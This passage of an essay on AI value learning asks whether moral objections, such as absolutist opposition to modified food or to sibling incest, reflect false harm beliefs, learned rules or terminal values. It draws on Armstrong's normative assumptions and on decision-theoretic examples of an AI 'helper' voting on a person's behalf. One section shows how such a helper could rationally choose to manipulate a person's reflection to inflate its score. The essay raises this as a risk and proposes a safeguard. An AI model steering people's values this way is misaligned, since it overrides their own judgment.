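At face value, these people have a p·h of zero and a large r + v. But Scott et al. asked the same questions about fishing that kills dolphins, and 72% of people were absolutely opposed to that. Presumably most of them, like Cassie with her tuna, object because dolphins die. If people give the absolutist answer even when they object to a harm, the answer is poor evidence that harm is irrelevant. Some may mean only that they can't imagine a benefit large enough to justify the practice. Others may not accept the premise that the risks are minor, just as readers didn't accept that Julie and Mark were fine.

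Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalyzed the survey and found that perceived risk and harm accounted for 30 times as much of the variation in absolutists' moral judgments as disgust did. They call the absolutists' stated indifference to consequences "empty absolutism." The original researchers rejected this in a reply, *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*. The correlation casts some doubt on the absolutists' claim to be indifferent to consequences, but it doesn't refute it, since people also expect more harm from what they already condemn.

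The dispute over disgust matters less for the observer than it may seem. Absolutists in the survey rated their disgust at people eating modified food at 5.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for perceived risks and benefits. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman replied in 2017 that the survey had not measured disgust properly. When they used a measure they considered proper, focused on the urge to keep something out of one's mouth, disgust played no apparent role. Opposition was instead associated with a tendency to find things creepy, which they interpret as sensitivity to a possible but uncertain threat.

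If they are right, many absolutists may have a harm belief after all. They would suspect a danger that nobody has identified, so refuting specific dangers would not reassure them. A helper could still offer them long-term safety studies or labels that let them avoid the food. If Scott et al. are right, the opponents have an aversion, but we still don't know whether they regard it as a value. Neither result would show that they object to genetic modification for its own sake.

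Teaching people the science is a more direct test. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues reported in 2019 that students who spent five weeks learning how genetic modification works came to view modified food more favorably, saw it as less risky and were more willing to eat it. This shows that beliefs matter to some people. But the average change could have come entirely from students who had worried about risk, while the firmest opponents kept their views.

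Slides from a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, report that counter-messages about safety, naturalness and playing God each changed the minds of between 9% and 18% of absolutists. A message that countered the moral objection changed the minds of 31%. So some absolutists respond to arguments, and moral arguments seem to work better than reassurance. The other 69% may not have believed the message, may have a terminal value that it didn't address, or may follow a rule about food that they have never thought of as needing a defense.

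People would have had time to learn such a rule. According to a review described in Neuroscience News' *Confronting ‘Yucky’ Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods*, a preference for natural things was already part of American and European life before genetically engineered food appeared. Someone who had learned to prefer natural food could have extended the rule to the new products without knowing much about them. Americans do know little about biotechnology. Scott et al. cite a quiz of four true-or-false questions on which Americans got 61% right, when guessing would get about 50%.

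An observer could learn more by asking about similar cases. Diabetics inject insulin made by genetically modified microbes, and farmers grow crops bred from seeds that were irradiated to cause mutations. An opponent who objects to tampering with nature itself should dislike both. Someone who accepts the irradiated crops but not the genetically modified ones may be following a rule about a particular label, or may not have known about the irradiation. If she learns about it and starts to object to those crops too, she is treating naturalness as something that matters. If she becomes willing to eat both, her objection was probably mostly to the label.

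The present evidence supports treating "absolute" opponents as a mixed group. Most have only said on a survey that they would oppose the food even if it were safe and useful. That is easy to say, and it doesn't show that they would still oppose the food if they really believed it was safe and useful. But some do seem unmoved by facts about safety, and calling the whole group misinformed would repeat the mistake of expecting Nora to change her mind once she hears that the siblings are happy.

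### When a means becomes an end

The tests work best when a rule and a value are separate, but a learned rule can become a terminal value. John Stuart Mill observed that people first want money for what it buys and may end up wanting it for itself. Cushman describes how model-free learning could produce a similar change. In a maze with a reward at the exit, a learner comes to value the last step because it leads to the reward. The value of that step then acts like a reward for the step before it, and so on back to the entrance. In the end the learner treats every step as good in itself, without knowing that any of them leads to the exit.

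Nora's objection to incest could have a history like this. Perhaps people in her great-grandmother's village banned incest because of deformed babies and feuds over land. Her grandmother enforced the ban to protect the family's reputation, and her mother enforced it to avoid upsetting her grandmother. Nora learned to object from her mother's facial expressions. She knows this history and believes none of the old reasons still hold, but she objects to incest anyway. She would give up something else she wants in order to prevent it, and she hopes her children will object to it too.

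As with any learned rule, an observer can attribute the aversion to her planner, as a rule that no longer serves its purpose, or to her reward function, in which case preventing incest has become one of the things she wants. Cushman notes that a reward function could cover actions, such as shoveling food into one's mouth, as easily as outcomes, such as having food in one's belly. The theory of learning does not determine which description is correct.

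On the tests, both descriptions predict that Nora will keep objecting when the old purpose disappears and after she hears where her objection came from. Both also predict that her objection will depend on her upbringing, extend to the same new cases and give way to the same large benefits. Even a gradual decline in her objection would not show which description is right. If she met many happy sibling couples and her rating sank from 4 to 1, one observer would say that a stored aversion had worn off, and another that she had slowly stopped valuing something.

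Better statistics won't help either. The calculation about dropping the rule assumed that half of the people with a learned rule would give it up and a tenth of those with a terminal value would. To measure these rates, a researcher would need a group already known to have terminal values, but could identify them only with a test like the ones under study.

The observer can still ask Nora how she would feel about losing the objection. She might feel relieved, or she might feel that she had become a worse person. Her answer is probably the best available evidence of how she would want a helper to treat her objection. But she may have learned to be ashamed of losing the objection from the same upbringing that led her to object, in which case the observer also has to ask whether her shame reflects a learned rule or a terminal value.

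## Choosing assumptions and acting under remaining uncertainty

Suppose the observer has run every test he can think of and still can't tell whether Nora's objection is an outdated rule or one of the things she wants. More observation won't settle it, so he needs a normative assumption. A helper who has to vote in Nora's place may have to choose one today.

### What a normative assumption does

Stuart Armstrong's blog post *Normative assumptions: regret* describes a normative assumption as one that favors one pair of planner and reward function over another pair that produces the same behavior. No observation could distinguish the two pairs, so none could show whether the assumption is true. Armstrong therefore treats it as part of the definition of what a person wants. We have to use our own judgment to decide whether that definition is a good one.

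His example is a person who receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. She may want the sword and be honest, or she may want the phone and like to mislead people. An observer who assumes that expressions of regret are sincere will conclude that she wants the sword. The assumption still allows the odd possibility that she wants the sword and wants to lie about it, but is so bad at getting what she wants that she tells the truth by mistake.

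To deal with that possibility, Armstrong lets her influence which gift she gets. If she reaches for the sword in many versions of the experiment and then says she is glad to have it, the simplest account is that she competently pursues what she says she wants. So although a preference for simple explanations can't identify anyone's values by itself, it becomes useful once an assumption has fixed what some of the behavior means.

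The assumption about regret fails when people don't mean what they say, as when they praise a present they dislike because a beloved relative is watching. The observer could list the situations in which people are sincere, but a long list of exceptions would restore much of the freedom the assumption was supposed to remove. One commenter also points out that someone who regrets every choice reveals nothing by regretting a particular one.

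Under this assumption, what Nora says after a vote would count as evidence. If she learns that the siblings were fine and wishes she had not voted against them, her vote was probably a mistake. If she votes to permit the act and regrets it for years, her objection looks more like a value.

### Four assumptions that could break the tie

Regret is only one source of evidence. The table compares four broader assumptions by how they treat a learned rule, such as Nora's, and a bare aversion, such as the student's refusal to drink juice that has touched a sterilized cockroach.

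| Assumption | A learned rule | A bare aversion |
|---|---|---|
| People pursue what they want, apart from a list of known errors | An error if outdated rules are on the list, otherwise a value | A value unless it is on the list |
| People's shared judgments of one another are roughly right | A value if others see it as central to who she is | Usually a quirk |
| A person's mental processes reveal her goals | A value if she thinks of the act as bad, but not if she merely reacts | Not a value, although her opinion of it may be |
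| Her own informed reflection decides | A value if she would keep it | A value if she would keep it |

Economists and engineers usually start by assuming that people are nearly rational. This works well when people's goals are ordinary. Drivers, for example, make mistakes, but few have goals that engineers wouldn't expect. Rawat and Rust describe a model that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

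The weakness is that any error missing from the list gets mistaken for a preference. In the comments on *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one commenter imagines an alien who sees chances for easy profit all around us and concludes from our inaction that we don't want to be rich. Another suggests pointing out one of these chances to a person. If she takes it, she probably just hadn't noticed it. But this commenter admits that it is hard to tell what people have noticed, since someone may have seen the chance long ago and forgotten it.

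How Nora's objection is treated depends on whether the list includes "following a rule after its purpose has lapsed," so whoever writes the list decides this in advance.

In 2019, Shah et al. tried to learn people's errors instead of listing them. Armstrong and Mindermann, who cite an earlier version of the work, call it a promising first try. One method starts by assuming that a person is rational apart from random noise, then adjusts a flexible model of her planning until it fits her behavior. Another learns how she plans from tasks where her goals are already known. The first method requires the assumption that her planning is close to rational, and the second that she plans the same way across tasks. The observer could learn how Nora plans by watching her play a game for money, but her mistakes in the game might have little to do with how she handles a taboo.

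We can rely on people's shared judgments instead of writing the list. In *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), Armstrong asks why nearly everyone regards anchoring as a bias. A shopper who hears a low random number offers less for a product, and nobody concludes that she values paying prices close to random numbers. If she offers less because the seller has insulted her, that seems partly reasonable. If the exchange will also be broadcast, refusing to reward the insult seems perfectly rational. She does the same thing in all three cases, but we think that an insult should matter to her and a random number should not. Armstrong concludes that much of what we call rationality is logic plus a theory of what shouldn't matter.

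A comment on the post extends this to money pumps, sequences of trades that leave a person with the same goods she started with but less money. Economists use them to prove that some preferences are irrational. But a person who enjoyed trading in circles could rationally pay for it, just as others pay for the cinema. We can call the preferences irrational only if we also assume that people don't care about the trading itself.

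Armstrong thinks we judge which preferences count partly by the stories we tell about ourselves. We tend to see a small, isolated preference as a quirk or a compulsion that we could lose without becoming a different person. The student's refusal of the juice fits that description, but the Malagasy food taboos don't because they are part of a whole way of honoring ancestors.

Neighbors' judgments are a poor check on a taboo, however, because the neighbors grew up with it too. If the observer asks a hundred of them whether Nora's objection to incest is a mistake, most will probably say no, but they may agree only because they had similar upbringings. Training a system on examples of honest and dishonest answers wouldn't solve this, because someone would have to label the examples, and Armstrong points out that the labels would also be human judgments. He suggests first teaching the system to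 recognize the emotions and stories that people consider important, then having it use these to interpret their answers. He admits that this also ultimately depends on human answers, but expects it to go wrong less badly than a system that invents its own categories.

### Looking inside the person

If neither behavior nor opinions are enough to separate the person's beliefs from her values, the observer might look at how she arrives at her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice holds two kings, and the cards she shares with Bob include another king and two tens, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which is improbable, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice can call or fold, either of which ends the hand, and she calls.

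*Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* describes a poker player whose call against Bob fits two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and call because she trusts the odds. Or she may want Bob, and think he will respond better to her advances later in the evening if he has won a lot of money. In that case, if she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens, she calls because she expects to lose.

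Suppose Alice is a computer program. One version could estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. Another could estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but anyone who reads the code can see which one is trying to win. Reading the code avoids the impossibility theorem, which concerns only behavior. But it requires a normative assumption, that a program wants the quantity it tries to increase. It also requires the names in the code to be accurate, since a variable named "chance of winning" might track something else.

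The parts of a brain don't come with labels saying what they represent, but *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* suggests that brain scans could help because they show, to some extent, how a brain handles particular concepts. In a later discussion, Armstrong says that most of what he hopes for from neuroscience is close to science fiction.

One objection to the poker example is that we could watch Alice for longer. If she glimpses Bob's cards, sees that he will lose and folds anyway, she probably isn't there for the money. Armstrong accepts this in *Figuring out what Alice wants* (2018), but replies that the inference already relies on assumptions about how people work. An Alice who wants Bob could behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money, but we ignore that possibility because she wouldn't fit our idea of a human being.

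In the comments on that post, Armstrong says more about what to look for in the brain. People often imagine a situation and mark some part of it as better or worse. He calls the imagined situation together with its mark a proto-preference, and he wants to build a person's values out of these while respecting what she thinks of her own preferences. He counts people's attitudes toward their reflexes as values, but not the reflexes themselves, so the student's wish to be less squeamish would count but her recoil from the juice would not. If Nora pictures the night in the cabin and thinks of it as bad, that counts for something, even if she learned to think so from her mother. Armstrong would rather give a proto-preference a very low weight than discard it.

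His critic in the discussion raises the problem of deciding which judgments in a person's brain are her own. When Nora imagines how her mother would react, her brain contains a model of her mother's judgments as well as Nora's. This matters a great deal for learned rules, because a rule learned in childhood may survive mainly as a parent's imagined disapproval. The critic also expected most neuroscientists to doubt that they could do any of this within ten years, but still said it seemed the most promising approach to value learning.

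### Letting the person decide

The critic roughly defined a person's values as what one would conclude they are, given plenty of time to reflect and plenty of information. If Nora does the reflecting, she decides for herself whether a rule or an aversion is one of her values. This seems the most attractive of the four assumptions for moral condemnation. It explains why a false belief about harm shouldn't count, since she would drop it, and it doesn't require her neighbors to approve of her.

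It is also hard to apply. Nora can't know what she would conclude until she has reflected, and her conclusion may depend on how she goes about it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Nora might keep her objection if she talked to her grandmother first but drop it if she met a happy couple first, in which case there is no single conclusion she would reach.

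A helper that arranges the reflection may also be tempted to steer it. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how this could happen without any ill will. Suppose that leaving Nora alone scores 5 by her present values. The helper could instead persuade her to be delighted by almost anything. That would score 4 by her present values, but 200 if her new wishes are what she really wants. A helper that gives this second possibility a probability of only 1% expects

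0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 4 = 5.96

from persuading her, so it does. One safeguard would be to fix the conditions of her reflection, including who speaks to her and in what order, before anyone knows which conclusion they favor.

Some people are still finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering that she enjoys thrillers most. If an observer knows only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, the observer can simply assume that her latest choice is her favorite, and the total error of this method stays close to her own. But they prove that under the same assumption about her losses, no method can reliably recover how strongly she prefers one option to another. If she ends up watching only thrillers, the observer can't tell whether she finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

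The observer can learn more if she settles into choosing with some randomness, picking better options more often but not always. Under the usual formula, the odds between two options depend on the difference in their value. If she chooses thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, thrillers are worth about 1 unit more to her. The size of that unit depends on how random her choices are, which the observer has to know.

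Moral reflection may be more like the first case. If Nora's verdicts settle on "permit" after years of thought, the observer learns which verdict she favors but not how much she would mind the other. A helper that has to weigh risks needs to know both. The model also treats her final preferences as the ones she had all along, but a viewer who comes to love thrillers may have discovered a taste or acquired one. Whether Nora discovered or acquired her preference is much of what the observer wanted to find out.

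### The charge of circularity

All four assumptions seem to presuppose an answer to the question they are supposed to settle. Armstrong's critic made this point about shared judgments. To use the assumptions people make about each other, a value learner would first have to infer them from people's behavior, and they are just as hard to identify from behavior as preferences are.

Armstrong agreed that this was no easier than finding the preferences directly, but he didn't think it was impossible. He also saw two advantages. Learning how people interpret one another would help us infer everyone's values, not just Nora's. And he thought these interpretations are part of what "human values" means, so there is no separate fact for them to get wrong. The critic still refused to let an AI act on what his own current ideas imply about someone's values, since he might have bad information or a confused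 philosophy.

The impossibility theorem applies to human observers too, yet people routinely judge what others want and often agree with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

This reply shows that relying on such assumptions is not a defect unique to machines, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are right. Neither agreement nor successful prediction is evidence that they are, because people with the same prejudice also agree, and the competing accounts of Nora all predict the same behavior. The circularity is less of a problem if the observer presents his assumption as a choice that others may dispute. As one commenter pointed out, treating the assumption as a definition also presupposes that there is no independent moral truth about what should count as a person's good. Someone who believes in such a truth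 could use the same assumptions as fallible guides to it.

### Acting before the cause is known

A helper sometimes has to act before this debate ends. Suppose it holds Nora's seat on the panel and has to vote on a case like Julie and Mark's. It is sure the act is harmless but unsure why Nora condemns it. The table gives made-up figures for the probability it assigns to each possible reason and for the loss to Nora from each verdict.

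| Cause of the condemnation | Probability | Loss if the helper permits | Loss if the helper forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| False harm belief | 0.3 | 0 | 6 |
| Learned rule | 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Terminal value | 0.3 | 10 | 0 |

If Nora worries only about harm, forbidding the act costs her 6 because she wants people like the siblings to be all right and the ban hurts them for nothing. If she objects to the act itself, permitting it costs her 10. A rule falls in between. The expected losses are

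Permit: 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.6

Forbid: 0.3 × 6 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.0

so without more information the helper should forbid.

Now suppose the helper can first ask a question that reveals the cause for certain, but asking adds a loss of 1 in time and annoyance. It would then permit the act if Nora has a harm belief and forbid it otherwise. The only other loss is 3 if she has a rule, which has a probability of 0.4, so the expected loss is 1.2 before counting the question. Adding the question brings it to 2.2, which is still lower than the 3.0 expected without asking. The helper should be willing to ask as long as the question adds no more than 1.8.

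A question that shows only whether Nora has a harm belief is just as good. If she doesn't, the helper forbids the act whether her objection comes from a rule or a terminal value, so it gains nothing by separating them. But if Nora loses 2 instead of 4 when the rule is broken, permitting the act is better in the case of a rule, so the helper needs to know which one is behind her objection.

| What the question reveals | Expected loss, including the cost of asking | Same, if breaking the rule costs 2 |
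|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the helper doesn't ask) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| The exact cause | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Whether it is a harm belief | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Whether it is a terminal value | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Whether it is a rule | 4.0 | 3.6 |

With the new figure, the helper can do as well by finding out only whether Nora has a terminal value as by learning the exact cause. Unfortunately, a terminal value is much harder to detect than a harm belief.

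The figures for a rule also rest on a hidden normative assumption. They can come from being undecided about whether the rule is only a shortcut for avoiding harm or has become part of what Nora wants. If it is a shortcut, the loss is 0 from permitting and 6 from forbidding, as with a harm belief. If it is part of what she wants, the loss might be 8 from permitting and 0 from forbidding. Giving each view equal weight produces the 4 and 3 in the table. A helper that was sure the rule is a shortcut would expect to lose 3.0 by permitting and 4.2 by forbidding, so it would permit. One that was sure the rule is a value would expect to lose 6.2 by permitting and 1.8 by forbidding, so it would forbid. The two helpers choose differently even though they agree about every fact. A helper that lets Nora's reflection decide can also ask her whether she would keep the rule.

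In the harm-belief row, the losses of 0 for permitting and 6 for forbidding are also doubtful, because they assume the act is harmless. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Nora is right about the harm, and that permitting the act would then cause a loss of 30. The expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 for permitting and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for forbidding. Forbidding is then better in all three rows, so asking about Nora's motives wouldn't change the decision, and the helper should investigate the harm instead.

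The table also leaves out what Julie and Mark want for themselves. If a ban makes them 2 points worse off whatever Nora's reasons are, the expected loss from forbidding rises to 5.0, and permitting, with an expected loss of 4.6, becomes the better vote. To add these points, the helper has to put Nora's losses and the siblings' losses on a common scale, which is another normative assumption.

Sometimes the helper can compromise. Suppose it could abstain, at a loss of 1 for a harm belief, 2 for a rule and 4 for a terminal value. Its expected loss would be 2.3, almost as low as if it asked about harm, and it wouldn't have to bother Nora.

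### Choosing what to ask

Real questions don't reveal for certain why someone condemns an act. The helper might tell Nora that nobody was hurt and see whether she stops condemning the act. As before, suppose that someone with a rule or a terminal value keeps condemning it with probability 0.9, and someone with a harm belief does so with probability 0.1 if she accepts the assurance and 0.9 if she rejects it. The helper permits the act if Nora stops and forbids it if she persists. If everyone with a harm belief accepts the assurance, the expected loss is 1.72, or 2.72 with the cost of asking, which is still better than the 3.0 from forbidding the act without asking. If a quarter of them reject it, the total is 3.08, which is worse than forbidding the act without asking. Royzman and colleagues found that readers of the sibling story reject such assurances far more often than that.

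Most current methods for choosing questions don't calculate losses. They look for the question that should reduce uncertainty the most, using

expected information = H(before) − average H(after the answer),

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. An even chance between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit. In Nora's case, learning the exact cause would provide 1.57 bits, learning whether it is a rule 0.97, and learning whether it is a harm belief 0.88. So a helper limited to yes-or-no questions that maximized information would ask whether Nora is following a rule. With the original figures, it would forbid the act after either answer, and it would have wasted the cost of asking. Asking about harm provides less information but saves 1.8 points before its cost. Maximizing information makes more sense for a learner that doesn't yet know what decisions it will face.

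Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, direct such questions at what earlier teaching left unclear. In one example, a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee and keeps it well away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a human. The robot sorts the features of the task into those the person taught well, those she neglected and those that are irrelevant, such as an apple on the table. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, starts afresh on the human and assumes that the apple doesn't matter. It then expects to learn most from a question about distance to the human, and it tells the person to concentrate on that distance when she compares two movements.

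In simulations, starting this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, the better starting point and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and each made the other more effective.

A helper could do something similar with Nora. If her past votes cover harm thoroughly but never involve adopted siblings, it should ask about them. However, the method has built-in normative assumptions. A language model helps decide which features are irrelevant, which means trusting people's shared judgments. And once the robot has told the person to concentrate on one feature, it treats her answer as if she had ignored the others. That may be reasonable when the feature is a mug's position, but someone told to think only about harm may be unable to ignore the taboo.

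Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of teaching slides, says that well-chosen comparisons can save 80% of the cost of collecting human judgments. The comparisons are chosen using Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate an unknown number. In the simplest models of choice, a comparison's information is proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the person picks the first option. This is 0.25 when she is equally likely to pick either option and 0.09 when she is 90% likely to pick one of them. To find out how much the act matters to Nora, the helper should therefore offer trade-offs she finds hard. But the wording of the question may also be most likely to change her answer on those trade-offs, so the helper should vary the wording.

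Another approach is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can lead people to express their preferences in the way a learning method assumes. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains AI systems on people's judgments.) They did this because a learner with a wrong model of how people state preferences may misjudge what those people want. A similar approach might teach Nora to take a stated 20% chance of harm at face value. It could also teach her to give answers that fit the model but misrepresent her views, like the students who dropped reasons they still held because they thought the interviewer expected it.

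### Conclusions that hold under every remaining explanation

The helper does not need to ask when all the remaining explanations lead to the same conclusion. With the original figures, once the helper has ruled out a harm belief, forbidding is better under both a rule (3 against 4) and a terminal value (0 against 10), so it is better whatever probabilities the helper assigns to those two explanations.

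Economists and computer scientists have made this idea precise for choices over time. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that an analyst can identify a quantity without identifying the reward function if the quantity is the same under every reward function that fits the observed choices. For the commuter who walks home through a park, one reward function may give her two routes total values of 7 and 5, and another that fits her behavior equally well may give them 10 and 8. The analyst can't tell which function is right, but under both the commuter prefers the first route by 2 points.

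Rawat and Rust cite work from 2021 and 2026 showing that this extends to some predictions about changed circumstances. It does not extend to predicting the commuter's walk after the council reroutes the path. Conclusions about how well off people would be can be as sensitive to the analyst's assumptions as predictions about what they would do.

The formula for Nora's rating, C = p·h + r + v, works in the same way. Suppose the observer knows that h is 4 and that r and v add up to 3, but not how the 3 points divide between them. He can still predict that she will rate the act 5 if she puts the chance of harm at 0.5, and 3 if she puts it at 0. He can't predict her exact rating once she learns that the rule's purpose has lapsed. If she drops the points that come from the rule and puts the chance of harm at 0, her rating could be anywhere from 0 to 3. That range is still enough to predict her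 vote if the panel forbids only acts that its members rate above 5.

"Every explanation that fits" has to mean every explanation the observer takes seriously. If he includes the one in which Nora wants the opposite of what she seems to want, he can still predict her votes, but he can't conclude anything about what would be good for her. The helper therefore has to make some normative assumption before it can look for robust conclusions, though it can repeat the analysis with different assumptions.

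All four assumptions compared above imply that a false belief in harm is an error. Any sensible list of errors includes mistaken beliefs, and people generally regard acting on false information as a mistake. Nora's own thinking would show that she was trying to protect the siblings, and she would change her mind if she learned the truth. A helper can therefore correct her belief, and decline to enforce a ban based on it, without choosing among the four assumptions. But the assumptions lead to different conclusions about a rule she has never examined, so a helper that votes on such a rule should tell her which one it used and give her a chance to object.
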